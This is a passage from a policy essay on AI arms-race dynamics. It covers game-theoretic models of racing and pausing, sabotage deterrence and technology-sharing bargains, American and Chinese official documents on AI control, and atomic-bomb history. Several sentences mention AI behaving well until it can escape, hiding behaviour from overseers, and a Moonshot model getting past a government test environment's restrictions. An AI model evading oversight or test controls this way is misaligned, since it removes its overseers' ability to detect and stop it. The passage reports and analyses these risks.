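Aschenbrenner wanted to use the lead late, during the period of rapid self-improvement. The table may understate the value of that plan, because Gan assumes that safety researchers learn at the same rate throughout. If powerful AI helped them learn much faster, a late pause would be more useful. But the second half of the journey takes only three months at full speed, so the government would have to recognize the right moment and act within weeks.

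### Why the lead might go to waste

The argument also depends on a government actually stopping. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has announced that it will pursue "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about alignment. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, a government committed to racing avoids any rule that might slow its own developers. To stop, it would have to reverse this policy just when it was closest to winning. OpenAI's record isn't encouraging either. It promised its alignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured, reportedly never delivered it, and disbanded the team in 2024.

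A rival will also respond to an attempt to get ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the case for racing with a prisoner's dilemma in which each state gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. The case for racing treats the rival's choice as fixed. If racing provokes a rival that would otherwise have held back, the state that races first gets 2 instead of 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but think this certainty is implausible.

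Whether China is already racing therefore matters a great deal. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but they fear it may feel compelled to try if Americans keep describing a race. Supporters of the lead-time argument could answer that China would hide such a project, and that by the time the evidence was clear it would be too late to get ahead. This is a serious objection, but the Chinese government could reason the same way about American intentions.

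Falling behind may make the rival more reckless too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also considered their opponent's earlier actions. Players in an experiment aren't governments, but the result agrees with the models in which a hostile and fairly capable state takes more risks when it trails. The careful state could gain several months for its own safety work while its rival cut back on safety to catch up.

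The leading state might also accept serious danger to stay in front. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, cites the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, it says similar reasoning could lead officials to "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if they found falling behind unacceptable. With the earlier numbers for two equal rivals, a government that considered defeat as bad as catastrophe would break a joint pause at any risk below 39%.

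A lead doesn't guarantee the outcome, either. Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States would have to intimidate China into accepting its safety regime, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. They argue that China would also have to refrain from attacking the project before it finished. Spies might also steal the work that the lead depends on.

A careful state that is losing may do more good by making its rival's AI safer than by catching up, even if it cares who wins. Grace describes a model in which each side divides its effort between safety and capability, and half of one side's safety work also benefits the other. In one case, the rival puts all its effort into capability, and if you put all of yours into safety, your chance of winning falls from 50% to zero. Unaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in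 a mediocre future, and the rival is somewhat more likely than you to misuse a victory. Putting everything into safety is still your best choice in this case, because it takes the rival halfway to a safe system. This result depends on values Grace made up, and particularly on whether the rival uses the research.

### What changes if nobody can solve the problem

A lead is no use if nobody can control superintelligence with present methods and another year or two won't change that. In Gan's model, if safety research makes no progress, a longer pause doesn't make later systems any safer, and running the existing ones for longer adds to the danger.

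Grace describes an extreme version of the arms race in which anyone who builds AI destroys everything. If your rival builds, you lose ten units by pausing and eleven by building, because building itself uses up one. So you should pause whatever your rival does. Grace argues that even without such certainty, it makes little sense to race to be responsible for a problem you are nowhere near solving, especially if racing leaves you less time to solve it.

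"Unsolvable" is therefore a safer message than "hard but solvable" for discouraging a government from racing, though it is harder to defend because many experts are more optimistic. Campaigners can't honestly choose a message just for its effect, but they can say how much time they think the work needs and whether a national lead could plausibly provide it. A government told that the work needs decades has much less reason to race for a one-year lead than one told only that it needs more time.

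But a government convinced that nobody can control superintelligence also has a very strong reason to stop anyone else from building it, by force if necessary.

### When safer AI leads to more risk

Warnings that describe the problem as solvable also tend to attract money for solving it. If the money leads to better alignment methods, governments may feel safe enough to race harder.

This is risk compensation, which Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* compares to people taking more risks when they wear seatbelts or bicycle helmets. SPT stands for "safety-performance tradeoff", meaning that with the knowledge they have at any time, developers can build a more capable system or a safer one, but not both. Better safety methods let a developer use the same level of capability with less risk, or accept the old level of risk and use a more capable system.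 Competition pushes developers towards the second choice.

The extra risk usually cancels only part of the benefit, but cancels all of it in some versions of the model. According to Modeling Cooperation, total risk rises only if the improvement applies at every level of capability and the chance of winning follows a particular formula. They consider this combination highly unlikely in practice.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds a wider range of cases in which safety improvements backfire. In their model, two states with equal knowledge of a technology can each use either the most powerful version they can build or a weaker version they understand better. The first to use it successfully wins. In one example, the weaker version causes a disaster 5% of the time, wins 45% of the time, and otherwise achieves nothing. The powerful version achieves nothing only 5% of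 the time, but it is more dangerous. If neither state wins in a round, each has a 25% chance of mastering the technology and can then use it without risk.

The winner scores 0, both states score −1 in a disaster, and the loser's score depends on how hostile the states are to each other. The table shows the total chance of disaster if they settle on the safest behaviour that neither has a reason to abandon.

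| Risk from using the powerful version | Moderate hostility (defeat scores −0.3) | High hostility (defeat scores −0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 9% | 23% |
| 18% | 19% | 19% |
| 8% | 8% | 8% |

When the powerful version carries a 22% risk, moderately hostile states both choose the weaker one. If researchers lower that risk to 18%, each state becomes willing to use the powerful version, and the total risk more than doubles. The powerful version's risk has to fall to about 8% before these states are safer than they were at 22%. Very hostile states use the powerful version even at 22%, so every reduction in its risk makes them safer.

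The jump is this large partly because the states have only two versions to choose from. Real governments can adjust gradually, which would probably make the effect smaller. But in both models, safety research helps most when developers are already taking nearly all the risks they can. A modest improvement in safety is more likely to backfire when fear is holding developers back, and warnings are meant to create that kind of restraint.

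The choice of which version to make safer also matters. Suppose researchers reduce the risk from the weaker version in the middle row of the table from 5% to 1%. The moderately hostile states can then go back to using it, and the total chance of disaster falls from 19% to about 2%. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe therefore suggest that researchers sometimes work on making less powerful versions safe, or wait to share an advance until it reduces the danger substantially.

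Governments might also respond to progress that isn't real. If the powerful version in the example only seems safer and still carries a 22% risk, the moderately hostile states will use it and face a 23% chance of disaster. A reassuring announcement about alignment can therefore do more damage than a small but real improvement. Rendall and colleagues worry that apparent success in aligning AI will make governments complacent, as decades without a nuclear war have made them complacent about deterrence.

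In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, by contrast, faster safety research can make restraint easier, because two firms that advance only as fast as that research then give up less. In the earlier example, where safety research was half as fast as AI development can be, pacing required a yearly risk of disaster above 5%. If safety research is 80% as fast, any risk above 2% is enough, though the firms may still race even when safety research is nearly as fast as AI development. More money for alignment can thus support restraint when rivals have tied their speed to its progress, but otherwise it may encourage them to go faster.

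Even a large increase in safety research may do little if nobody limits speed. Gan's companies normally use 5% of their computing power for safety research. If a rule made every company use 25%, the chance of catastrophe in a race would fall from 75% to 54%. If they all slowed to the speed that was best for them as a group, it would fall to 4%.

### Deterring a race by threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state will instead try to stop a rival from building AI that could dominate it or escape control. The state can hack the rival's project, damage its equipment or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If each state knows that the others would disable a dangerous project, it has less reason to start one.

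A threat of this kind works only if the rival believes it, and attacking another great power is very risky. Fear of losing control of AI can make the threat more believable. Suppose A's rival is about to finish, with a 15% chance of losing control. As before, a safe win scores 1, a safe defeat 0, and loss of control −C. If A does nothing, its expected score is −0.15C. If A attacks, it has a 60% chance of setting the rival back and restoring an even and safe contest, which is worth 0.5 to A. If the attack fails, A still faces the expected score of −0.15C. Whether or not the attack succeeds, the risk of war lowers A's expected score by 0.5.

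On these made-up numbers, A should attack if C is above about 2.2. A warning that raised C from 1 to 5 would therefore make A's threat to attack credible. If the rival knew this, it might decide not to start.

However, A can have a reason to attack even if it doesn't fear loss of control. If it thinks a safe defeat would be as bad as victory would be good, so that defeat scores −1 instead of 0, attacking is better at any value of C. Claims about the power of superintelligence can therefore make sabotage as attractive as claims about its danger do. Claims that superintelligence is near make an attack more urgent.

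The rival could hide or protect its project instead of giving it up. If this reduces the attack's chance of success from 60% to 20%, A should attack only if C is above about 13. A secret project would be harder to sabotage, but it would also be harder to inspect, and outside researchers would have less chance to notice that it was unsafe. The threat of attack could therefore deter a rival whose project is easy to find, but encourage another to hide its work.

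Even a state that develops AI openly may not know what would provoke an attack. As Rendall and colleagues observe, states can't count AI as easily as missiles, and their tests of what AI can do are imprecise. Two governments might disagree about whether a training run was an ordinary commercial project or an attempt at domination. A state that expected an attack whatever it did would have little reason to hold back, and might hurry to finish its project before the attack came.

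It is also unclear whether sabotage would work. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and the American and Chinese data centres belong to nuclear powers. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war over an activity that still looks harmless. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also doubt the idea in their 2025 essay, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. An attack may only delay a project, and better algorithms could eventually let states build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

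Whether a government would take the risk depends partly on how seriously it takes superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think officials are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which leads them to underestimate the danger but also makes a preventive war less likely. A successful warning would remove that protection. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it thought a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. The temptation would be strongest if the rival's AI was visibly improving itself, leaving little time for talks. Taiwan makes this more dangerous, because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already in dispute.

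Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include preventive war among the risks of racing, but they think carefully designed deterrence measures might be part of an alternative to a race. A threat should be less dangerous if it enforces an agreement, because the agreement can specify what is forbidden and give an accused state a chance to show that it has complied. Fear makes a threat to sabotage more credible with or without an agreement, but without one, each government has to guess what the other would attack.

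### Sharing discoveries to keep a rival out

A leading state could also give its rival a reason to stay out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models such a bargain and compares it with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and could get help with civilian nuclear technology in return.

Two states do AI research in the model. Each discovery brings ordinary benefits, such as economic growth, but may also be the one that leads to transformative AI. The first state to reach transformative AI gains a permanent advantage, and the other suffers a permanent loss. Research by either state sometimes causes accidents that harm both.

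Under the bargain, the state behind stops its own research. Whenever the leader discovers something new, it gives the other state one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the agreement, both resume racing. The state behind gets useful technology without paying for the research, and the leader can be sure of reaching transformative AI first. Fewer accidents happen because only one state is experimenting.

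The size of the gap can decide whether the bargain lasts. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the bargain works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the leader is one ahead, the other state would rather try to overtake it. If the leader is three or more ahead, it no longer fears being overtaken enough to keep sharing. This contradicts the advice to build the longest possible lead, because a leader that follows it may lose its reason to keep the bargain, and its rival can foresee this.

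A bargain can work when one state is very far behind, if the ordinary benefits of AI are small. The state behind then gives up because it has no realistic chance of winning and little else to gain from research. But AI is already valuable to companies and armies, so a state has reasons to continue its research even if it expects to come second. If these benefits are too large, no bargain works, whatever the gap between the states.

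In this model, fear can make the leader more willing to share. If accidents are harmful enough, the leader will keep sharing however far ahead it is, just to stop the other state from experimenting. Higher stakes can also encourage sharing, although they make many other agreements harder. When Stafford and Trager make losing less harmful in their example, the leader has less to fear from a race and refuses to share, however large or small its lead.

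Paying the other state to stay out of the race is sometimes less reliable than sharing technology with it. If the leader only pays, its lead keeps growing until the other state can no longer catch up, and then the leader can stop paying. The other state knows this and may refuse the deal from the start. Shared discoveries keep it close enough to rejoin the race if the leader cheats. This threat can sustain some bargains even if the leader can't tell whether the other state is doing secret research, particularly when transformative AI is far away or accidents would be very damaging.

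According to Gan, if every company published its discoveries about capability at once, none could get ahead, and they would slow down to the pace that was best for all of them. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can use what they publish. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader shares only older discoveries, so it can stay ahead.

The bargain would give a careful leader the time that Aschenbrenner wanted, without requiring it to outrun anyone. But the state behind would have to accept that its rival would get to transformative AI first. In the model, it accepts because its chance of winning is too small to make racing worthwhile. A real government might refuse if it expected the winner to overthrow it. The accidents in the model also happen during the research beforehand, and the winner controls transformative AI once it is built. If the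 main danger is that even a patient leader would lose control, keeping the other state out of the race would remove one source of pressure on the leader but wouldn't solve the control problem.

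## What governments have written about control

By August 2026, the American and Chinese governments had both acknowledged in official documents that AI systems can be hard to control. Officials drew three conclusions from this. Some treated poor control as a defect to fix so that they could use AI in more places. Others accepted it for the sake of speed. Chinese regulators also described it as a threat to humanity, which is what campaigners hope every government will conclude.

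These beliefs changed the safeguards much more than the pace of development. None of the main American documents limits how quickly anyone may develop more powerful AI. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, mentions no such limit in China's documents either.

### A defect to fix

In October 2024, President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the first American strategy for AI and national security. He wanted agencies to adopt AI with "responsible speed", because the United States would otherwise risk losing ground to its competitors. But he also acknowledged that AI could cause unintended harm, and his definition of AI safety covered unintended behaviour by AI models.

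In a memorandum, Biden gave the government's AI Safety Institute 180 days to pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their release. Some of the tests concerned people misusing a model, for example to make biological weapons. Others, closer to loss of control, would examine whether a model could behave maliciously on its own or automate the development of other dangerous models. Biden also wanted military AI to stay within a human chain of command. But the tests were voluntary and companies did not have to wait for the results, so the memorandum added safeguards without slowing development.

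Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told officers at the National War College that safety would let the armed forces move faster, because "uncertainty breeds caution" and people hesitate to use a system they don't trust. He compared AI to the early railways, where safety standards had allowed trains to run faster.

Sullivan's argument presents risk compensation, or using extra safety to gain speed, as a benefit. This can make sense for railways, whose operators can learn from a derailment and carry on. But railways are a poor guide to superintelligence, because losing control of it might leave nobody able to learn from the mistake. Sullivan's argument is stronger for uses such as logistics and intelligence analysis, which he was mostly talking about.

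Sullivan also said that experts disagreed widely about the future of AI. Some had told him that it would keep improving exponentially, perhaps with enormous consequences within the decade, and others that progress would soon level off. He concluded that the government had to prepare for the whole range. In the same speech, he warned that America's lead was "not guaranteed" and called for the country to deploy AI faster than its rivals. Yet he also supported talks with China about the risks of AI, which had begun in Geneva that May. The Biden administration was thus trying to speed up adoption, add tests and talk to its rival at the same time.

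President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI as soon as he returned to office, but his administration went on to make a similar argument about safety research. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) begins with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI and must win it, just as it won the space race. It also contains an admission that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". The White House reasoned from this in four steps:

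1. Engineers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output.
2. It is therefore hard to predict what the model will do.
3. This makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake.
4. Research breakthroughs would let the United States use AI more fully in national security.

The plan therefore recommends that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a programme on interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), control, and resistance to attack. It also proposes a hackathon in which academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems.

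The White House considered AI unpredictable but still wanted the armed forces to adopt it aggressively and American industry to develop a "try-first" culture. Its concern affected which research it wanted to fund, but not how fast it wanted AI adopted. If the research succeeds, the armed forces will have one less reason to be cautious. The research could still reduce the danger, since a method for controlling a model is useful whatever the motive for developing it.

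The Insurance Journal opinion article *‘AI Action Plan’ Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025) complained that the plan ignored the systems that would be hardest to understand. The White House did discuss new dangers from the most powerful models, such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it was largely worried about who would have such models. It reasoned that because America leads, the risks in American models are probably a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon possess. This reasoning supports both testing the models and staying ahead.

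The White House also recommended collecting intelligence on foreign frontier projects and using location features in AI chips to check that no chips had reached "countries of concern". The plan uses these features to keep computing power away from a rival, though similar features might one day help rivals verify a joint pause.

### A cost to accept for speed

In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He described military AI as a race for the foreseeable future, in which "speed wins". He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

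Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of public release. He told staff to weigh risks as if the country were at war, and his list of "blockers" to eliminate included obstacles in testing and certification. A new Barrier Removal Board could waive any requirement not set by law. One of his seven leading projects would develop AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to striking targets.

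Hegseth didn't define "alignment", so his meaning is uncertain. He may have meant that AI systems don't reliably do what people intend, but the surrounding passages are about slow offices and outdated procedures, so he could also have meant agreement within the department. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* takes the sentence to be about AI systems. If that is right, Hegseth knew about the control problem and decided to go ahead anyway. If it isn't, the sentence is not evidence of his view of the problem, although his impatience with testing suggests a similar willingness to go ahead.

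Even on the first reading, Hegseth was accepting a different risk from the one campaigners warn about. He was discussing how quickly to use models that companies had already released. A model that identifies the wrong target can kill people without destroying humanity's future. An official could tolerate such errors for speed and still refuse to risk building superintelligence.

However, the strategy could speed up development. Hegseth made quick delivery of the latest models a primary criterion for choosing suppliers, so companies that want military contracts have another reason to keep up with the frontier. AI agents can also do more damage if they are already helping to run battles when someone loses control of them.

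Hegseth also assumed that the race would continue. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that is sure its rival will race can rationally race too, even if it is quite afraid of losing control of AI. Hegseth could therefore have had some of that fear and still reached his conclusion. He didn't consider what the United States should do if China were willing to stop.

The department has acted on at least part of the strategy. GenAI.mil, a platform that gives department staff access to commercial models, had 80,000 daily users when it started in December 2025 and 1.5 million by June 2026, according to The Decoder. That is about half of the department's three million civilian and military personnel.

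In July 2026, the Navy adopted its own strategy, which GovCIO's *Navy CTO* quotes as containing the same sentence about imperfect alignment, this time as the result of a "wartime footing". In a war, delay can immediately lead to deaths, so commanders have good reason to use tools they would otherwise test for longer. The Navy wants its staff to reason this way before a major war has begun, which makes delay look dangerous whether or not a rival is about to attack.

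DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the seven-page document treats data and AI as equal to munitions in their importance to combat. It calls for language models and AI agents that can work aboard warships when an enemy has jammed their communications. A new AI War Council would approve some wartime changes to the rules in advance. If an agent malfunctioned on a ship without communications, the crew would have to notice and stop it without help from specialists ashore.

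The U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026) says that the service will "push risk determinations to the lowest level". This makes sense when each unit faces its own risks and knows them best. But if hundreds of units use the same model, they share its flaws. An officer might reasonably accept a small chance of failure on one ship without considering that the same failure could affect the whole fleet at once.

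The Department of the Air Force (2026) took a slightly different position in April. It told its data and AI board to switch from managing risk to "aggressive barrier removal", and it wanted testers to gather enough evidence for a quick decision instead of completing an exhaustive checklist. But it left out the sentence about imperfect alignment and asked for continuous safety assessments, robust fallback mechanisms and a standard of trustworthiness that depends on the risk of the mission. Software that schedules repairs would presumably need less evidence than software that chooses targets.

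Officials who want speed can therefore keep many of their safeguards. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* largely supports Hegseth's strategy. It proposes that the department keep evaluating a system whenever the Barrier Removal Board waives a rule for it. The department would also track how long it takes to return to an earlier version. These measures would help more with a model that makes visible mistakes than with one that behaves well until it has a chance to escape.

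### Seeing powerful models first

On June 2, 2026, two months after Anthropic's announcement about Mythos Preview, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He ordered the National Security Agency and other agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. Developers of the most capable models can give the government access up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The government would also help choose those partners, so that hospitals, banks and others could strengthen their defences early.

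The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before their release. But the order lists far fewer dangers than Biden's.

| Document | What the government would test models for |
|---|---|
| Biden's memorandum, October 2024 | Cyberattacks; biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons; malicious behaviour without human direction; automated development of other dangerous models |
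| Trump's Action Plan, July 2025 | Cyberattacks; biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons; hidden backdoors and other malicious behaviour in foreign models |
| Trump's executive order, June 2026 | Advanced cyber capabilities |

Only Biden's memorandum explicitly includes tests of whether an American model might act dangerously on its own. The order is about cybersecurity and doesn't mention them. Officials may still be testing for other dangers, but a model could pass through the order's whole process without anyone asking whether its developers could control it.

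The order also does little to slow development. Taking part is voluntary, and Trump expressly ruled out using the order to create a compulsory licence. A developer that gave the government 30 days with a new model could spend that time training the next one.

Burg and Worcester (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* that Trump had postponed an earlier draft of the order. He explained in May that he didn't want to do anything to get in the way of America's lead, according to the newsletter binarybreakaway (2026) in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*. He signed once he had a version that he apparently thought wouldn't get in the way.

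In practice, the government was stricter than the order. It temporarily kept Anthropic's Fable 5 model from the public, as The Decoder also reports. This shows it was willing to delay a model's release, but not that it wanted to slow the research behind it.

Three days after the order, Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). It directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster and, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*, bars commercial suppliers from disabling systems that the armed forces depend on. Hegseth had already demanded contracts allowing "any lawful use" of a model, and the administration had locked Anthropic out of government systems after the company insisted on limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

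In this dispute, control means the government's power over its suppliers, not people's power over AI. The two can conflict. Suppose a developer discovers that one of its models is deceiving users and wants to switch it off everywhere. A general would understandably object to losing the model during an operation. But if the developer can't withdraw it, the armed forces need to be able to recognize the problem and shut the model down themselves.

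### A threat to every country

Chinese officials have written more directly about AI escaping human control. In September 2024, a safety framework was published under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. It says nobody can rule out future AI obtaining resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, to the point of competing with humans for control.

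The regulator released an expanded version a year later. It added a description of how AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before any of this happened, and the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". The principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival and development, according to an expert commentary on the regulator's website. These descriptions come from the Reuters report in The Straits Times.

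In May 2026, the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents, which carry out tasks with much less supervision than a chatbot. Under the guidelines, developers have to get better at discovering improper behaviour, intervening, blocking it and recovering from it, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. "Operational loss of control" appears alongside ordinary security problems such as software vulnerabilities. The phrase could cover an agent deleting the wrong files, which is a much smaller problem than the framework's scenario.

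The guidelines would also work poorly against a sudden leap in intelligence, because they depend on someone noticing an agent misbehaving in time to stop it. An AI system that became far more capable almost overnight might hide its behaviour or get around the controls before anyone reacted. A government that took this possibility seriously would want to find out how to control such a system before building it, which would probably mean slowing down. The guidelines instead require developers to improve their safeguards while they continue development.

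President Xi Jinping gave the subject more political weight in July 2026, when he told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". Taken literally, this would forbid building any system that nobody knows how to control. It could also mean that developers should add good controls during development. In August, a senior foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up its research into a broader AI law, which might eventually settle which reading applies.

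China's support for open-weight models makes the principle harder to apply. Anyone can download these models, so nobody can recall one that turns out to be dangerous. Chinese companies argue that openness helps security teams inspect models and use them for defence, and China's standards allow for testing by outside researchers. But experts told Reuters that people can modify and redistribute such models with little oversight. In August, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot got around the restrictions of a British government test environment, so Chinese developers face the control problem too.

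Other parts of the Chinese government want to move quickly. In 2017, the State Council set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Chinese military writers describe a shift towards "intelligentization", in which armies gain an advantage by using AI to decide and strike faster. A policy of military-civil fusion helps the armed forces adopt technology from companies and universities.

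The Chinese military is also buying AI. CSET studied 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts it awarded in 2023 and 2024. The main suppliers were state-owned companies and defence institutes, but many newer suppliers also won contracts. The Decoder reports that Georgetown researchers found the military testing AI for unmanned combat vehicles, ship tracking and target detection. These contracts are good evidence that the military wants to use AI widely, but they don't show that China is trying to build superintelligence first.

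The Chinese texts therefore come closest to what campaigners hope for, but the belief they express has led mainly to rules about how to build and use AI. The rules alone don't show whether that belief has also slowed any Chinese project.

### Why documents are weak evidence of belief

Officials write strategies to persuade people, so they choose arguments that suit the audience. When Sullivan told military officers that safety would help them move faster, he may have thought this was the best reason for safety rules, or just the one officers would accept. Chinese officials also have a reason to seem responsible to foreign governments, particularly while American officials talk about dominance. American officials could easily dismiss a Chinese safety framework as a bid for influence, since the Action Plan already calls for countering Chinese influence in international AI bodies.

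An official statement about the danger of losing control of AI can be weak evidence that a government fears it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there is a 30% chance that a government seriously fears losing control. If it does, there is an 80% chance that it will mention the danger in an official framework. If it doesn't, there is still a 50% chance, because mentioning the danger is easy and makes a good impression abroad. Seeing the danger mentioned should then raise a reader's estimate from 30% to only about 41%.

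Suppose the government instead limits its own largest training runs, which it might do 20% of the time if it were frightened and 1% of the time if it were not. The estimated probability that it is frightened should then rise to about 90%. Such a limit would be a signal that requires sacrifice, and neither government had sent one this clear by August 2026.

Asking what "China" or "the United States" believes can also be misleading, because each government includes both regulators, whose job is to look for dangers, and an army, whose job is to win wars. Different people wrote the Chinese framework and the Chinese military contracts, and both groups could be sincere. If the two conflict, outsiders can't easily tell which office would get its way.

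The American documents similarly differ from one another. The White House wanted more research because models were unpredictable, but six months later Hegseth wanted to deploy them faster despite imperfect alignment. The Navy's version of his sentence adds little evidence, because he had ordered the department's existing AI guidance to match his strategy. The Navy had spent more than a year on its document and started well before his memo, so somebody probably added the sentence later to conform. The Air Force was subject to the same strategy but left the sentence out, which may indicate more caution or just different editing.

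Some documents also matter more than others. In a debate described in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, Harvard students pointed out that the Action Plan mainly makes recommendations, whereas Hegseth's memo names the people responsible and sets deadlines. If nobody funds the research on control, the armed forces could deploy AI faster without the better understanding that was supposed to make it safe.

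The public can't read everything governments have written about control. Biden's memorandum had a classified annex, Hegseth's strategy refers to several, and the tests in Trump's June order are classified too. Officials might be far more worried about losing control than their public documents suggest. They might also have secret programmes that would make their public caution look insincere.

A new president can quickly replace even a sincere policy. Biden's memorandum lasted less than twenty months. In a fact sheet on the replacement, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House complained that Biden's memorandum had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". A Chinese official who had taken Biden's commitments to testing as a sign of lasting American caution would have been wrong.

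Readers disagree about what the replacement means. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from cautious governance to rapid adoption, while Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the two June directives as signs of a more cautious approach. CADE's *White House directs faster AI adoption across US national security agencies* describes the memorandum as combining faster adoption with oversight of reliability and accountability, which gives both readings some support. The memorandum looks like an acceleration compared with Biden's policy, but the June directives together look more careful than Trump's approach in his first months in office, when he gave technology companies a relatively free hand.

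Rivals study these documents too. Within three weeks of Trump's memorandum, a Chinese research centre published Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), which analyses both directives. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company Qihoo 360, thought the United States had restricted Fable 5 because it wanted an "absolute monopoly" on such capabilities. American officials may have seen the restriction as a precaution.

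A document can therefore affect the race even if it reveals little about what its writers believe. Hegseth's strategy gives Beijing reason to expect that the United States will keep racing, so a Chinese government frightened of AI has less reason to pause. China's safety framework could give Washington more reason to pause, but only if American officials believe that the people who wrote it can restrain the Chinese army.

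## Evidence from past weapons programmes and from simulations

Past decisions are a better guide than official documents to whether a government would give up a powerful technology because it was dangerous. Historians know what governments did after hearing a warning and can sometimes find out why. Warnings about atomic bombs, biological weapons and nuclear winter all reached American or Soviet leaders. In the clearest case of a government stopping, it had little to lose by doing so.

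### A warning that helped start the atomic bomb

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and tried to keep the idea secret. He changed his mind in 1939, after chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. That August, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had helped write. Einstein warned that a chain reaction might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. He asked the government to keep in touch with physicists and help them work faster.

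In his letter to Roosevelt, Einstein made three of the five claims a warning can contain: the technology was powerful, it might be near, and a rival might be ahead. He gave Roosevelt no reason to think that an American bomb would endanger Americans, so the letter could only encourage the United States to build one.

Even so, Roosevelt started slowly. His new uranium committee set aside $6,000 for experiments, whereas the Manhattan Project later took about 0.4% of American GDP in its most expensive year. Roosevelt approved a serious programme in October 1941, after British scientists had concluded that a bomb was feasible and could be ready in time to affect the war. Historians therefore disagree about how much Einstein's letter mattered. American research might have started later without it, but the British findings would still have reached Washington. Roosevelt seems to have acted less on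 Einstein's warning than on later evidence that physicists could build the bomb soon.

Germany's leaders decided in June 1942 not to attempt a programme like the Manhattan Project, because it would take years and the war economy was short of materials and workers. The Americans learned this only in late 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the project, but nearly all of his colleagues stayed. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) cites the former nuclear war planner Daniel Ellsberg, who observed that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose.

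Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), conclude from nuclear history that fears of a race "can be overblown and costly". They accept that sprinting for a new weapon is not always a mistake. In 1939 it would have been reckless to assume that Germany wasn't trying to build a bomb, since fission was a German discovery. The Manhattan Project's continued haste in 1944 and 1945 is much harder to defend, because the original reason for hurrying had gone.

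Secrecy didn't keep other countries out of the race either. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on fission. He guessed from this that the research had become secret, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb project. Stalin began a small one the following year, though reports from his spies in Britain and America probably mattered more than Flyorov's letter.

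### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American project, raised the possibility that an atomic explosion would be hot enough to start a fusion reaction in the air and burn up the whole atmosphere, killing the people who built the bomb along with everyone else. His warning is therefore a much closer parallel to loss of control of AI than Einstein's.

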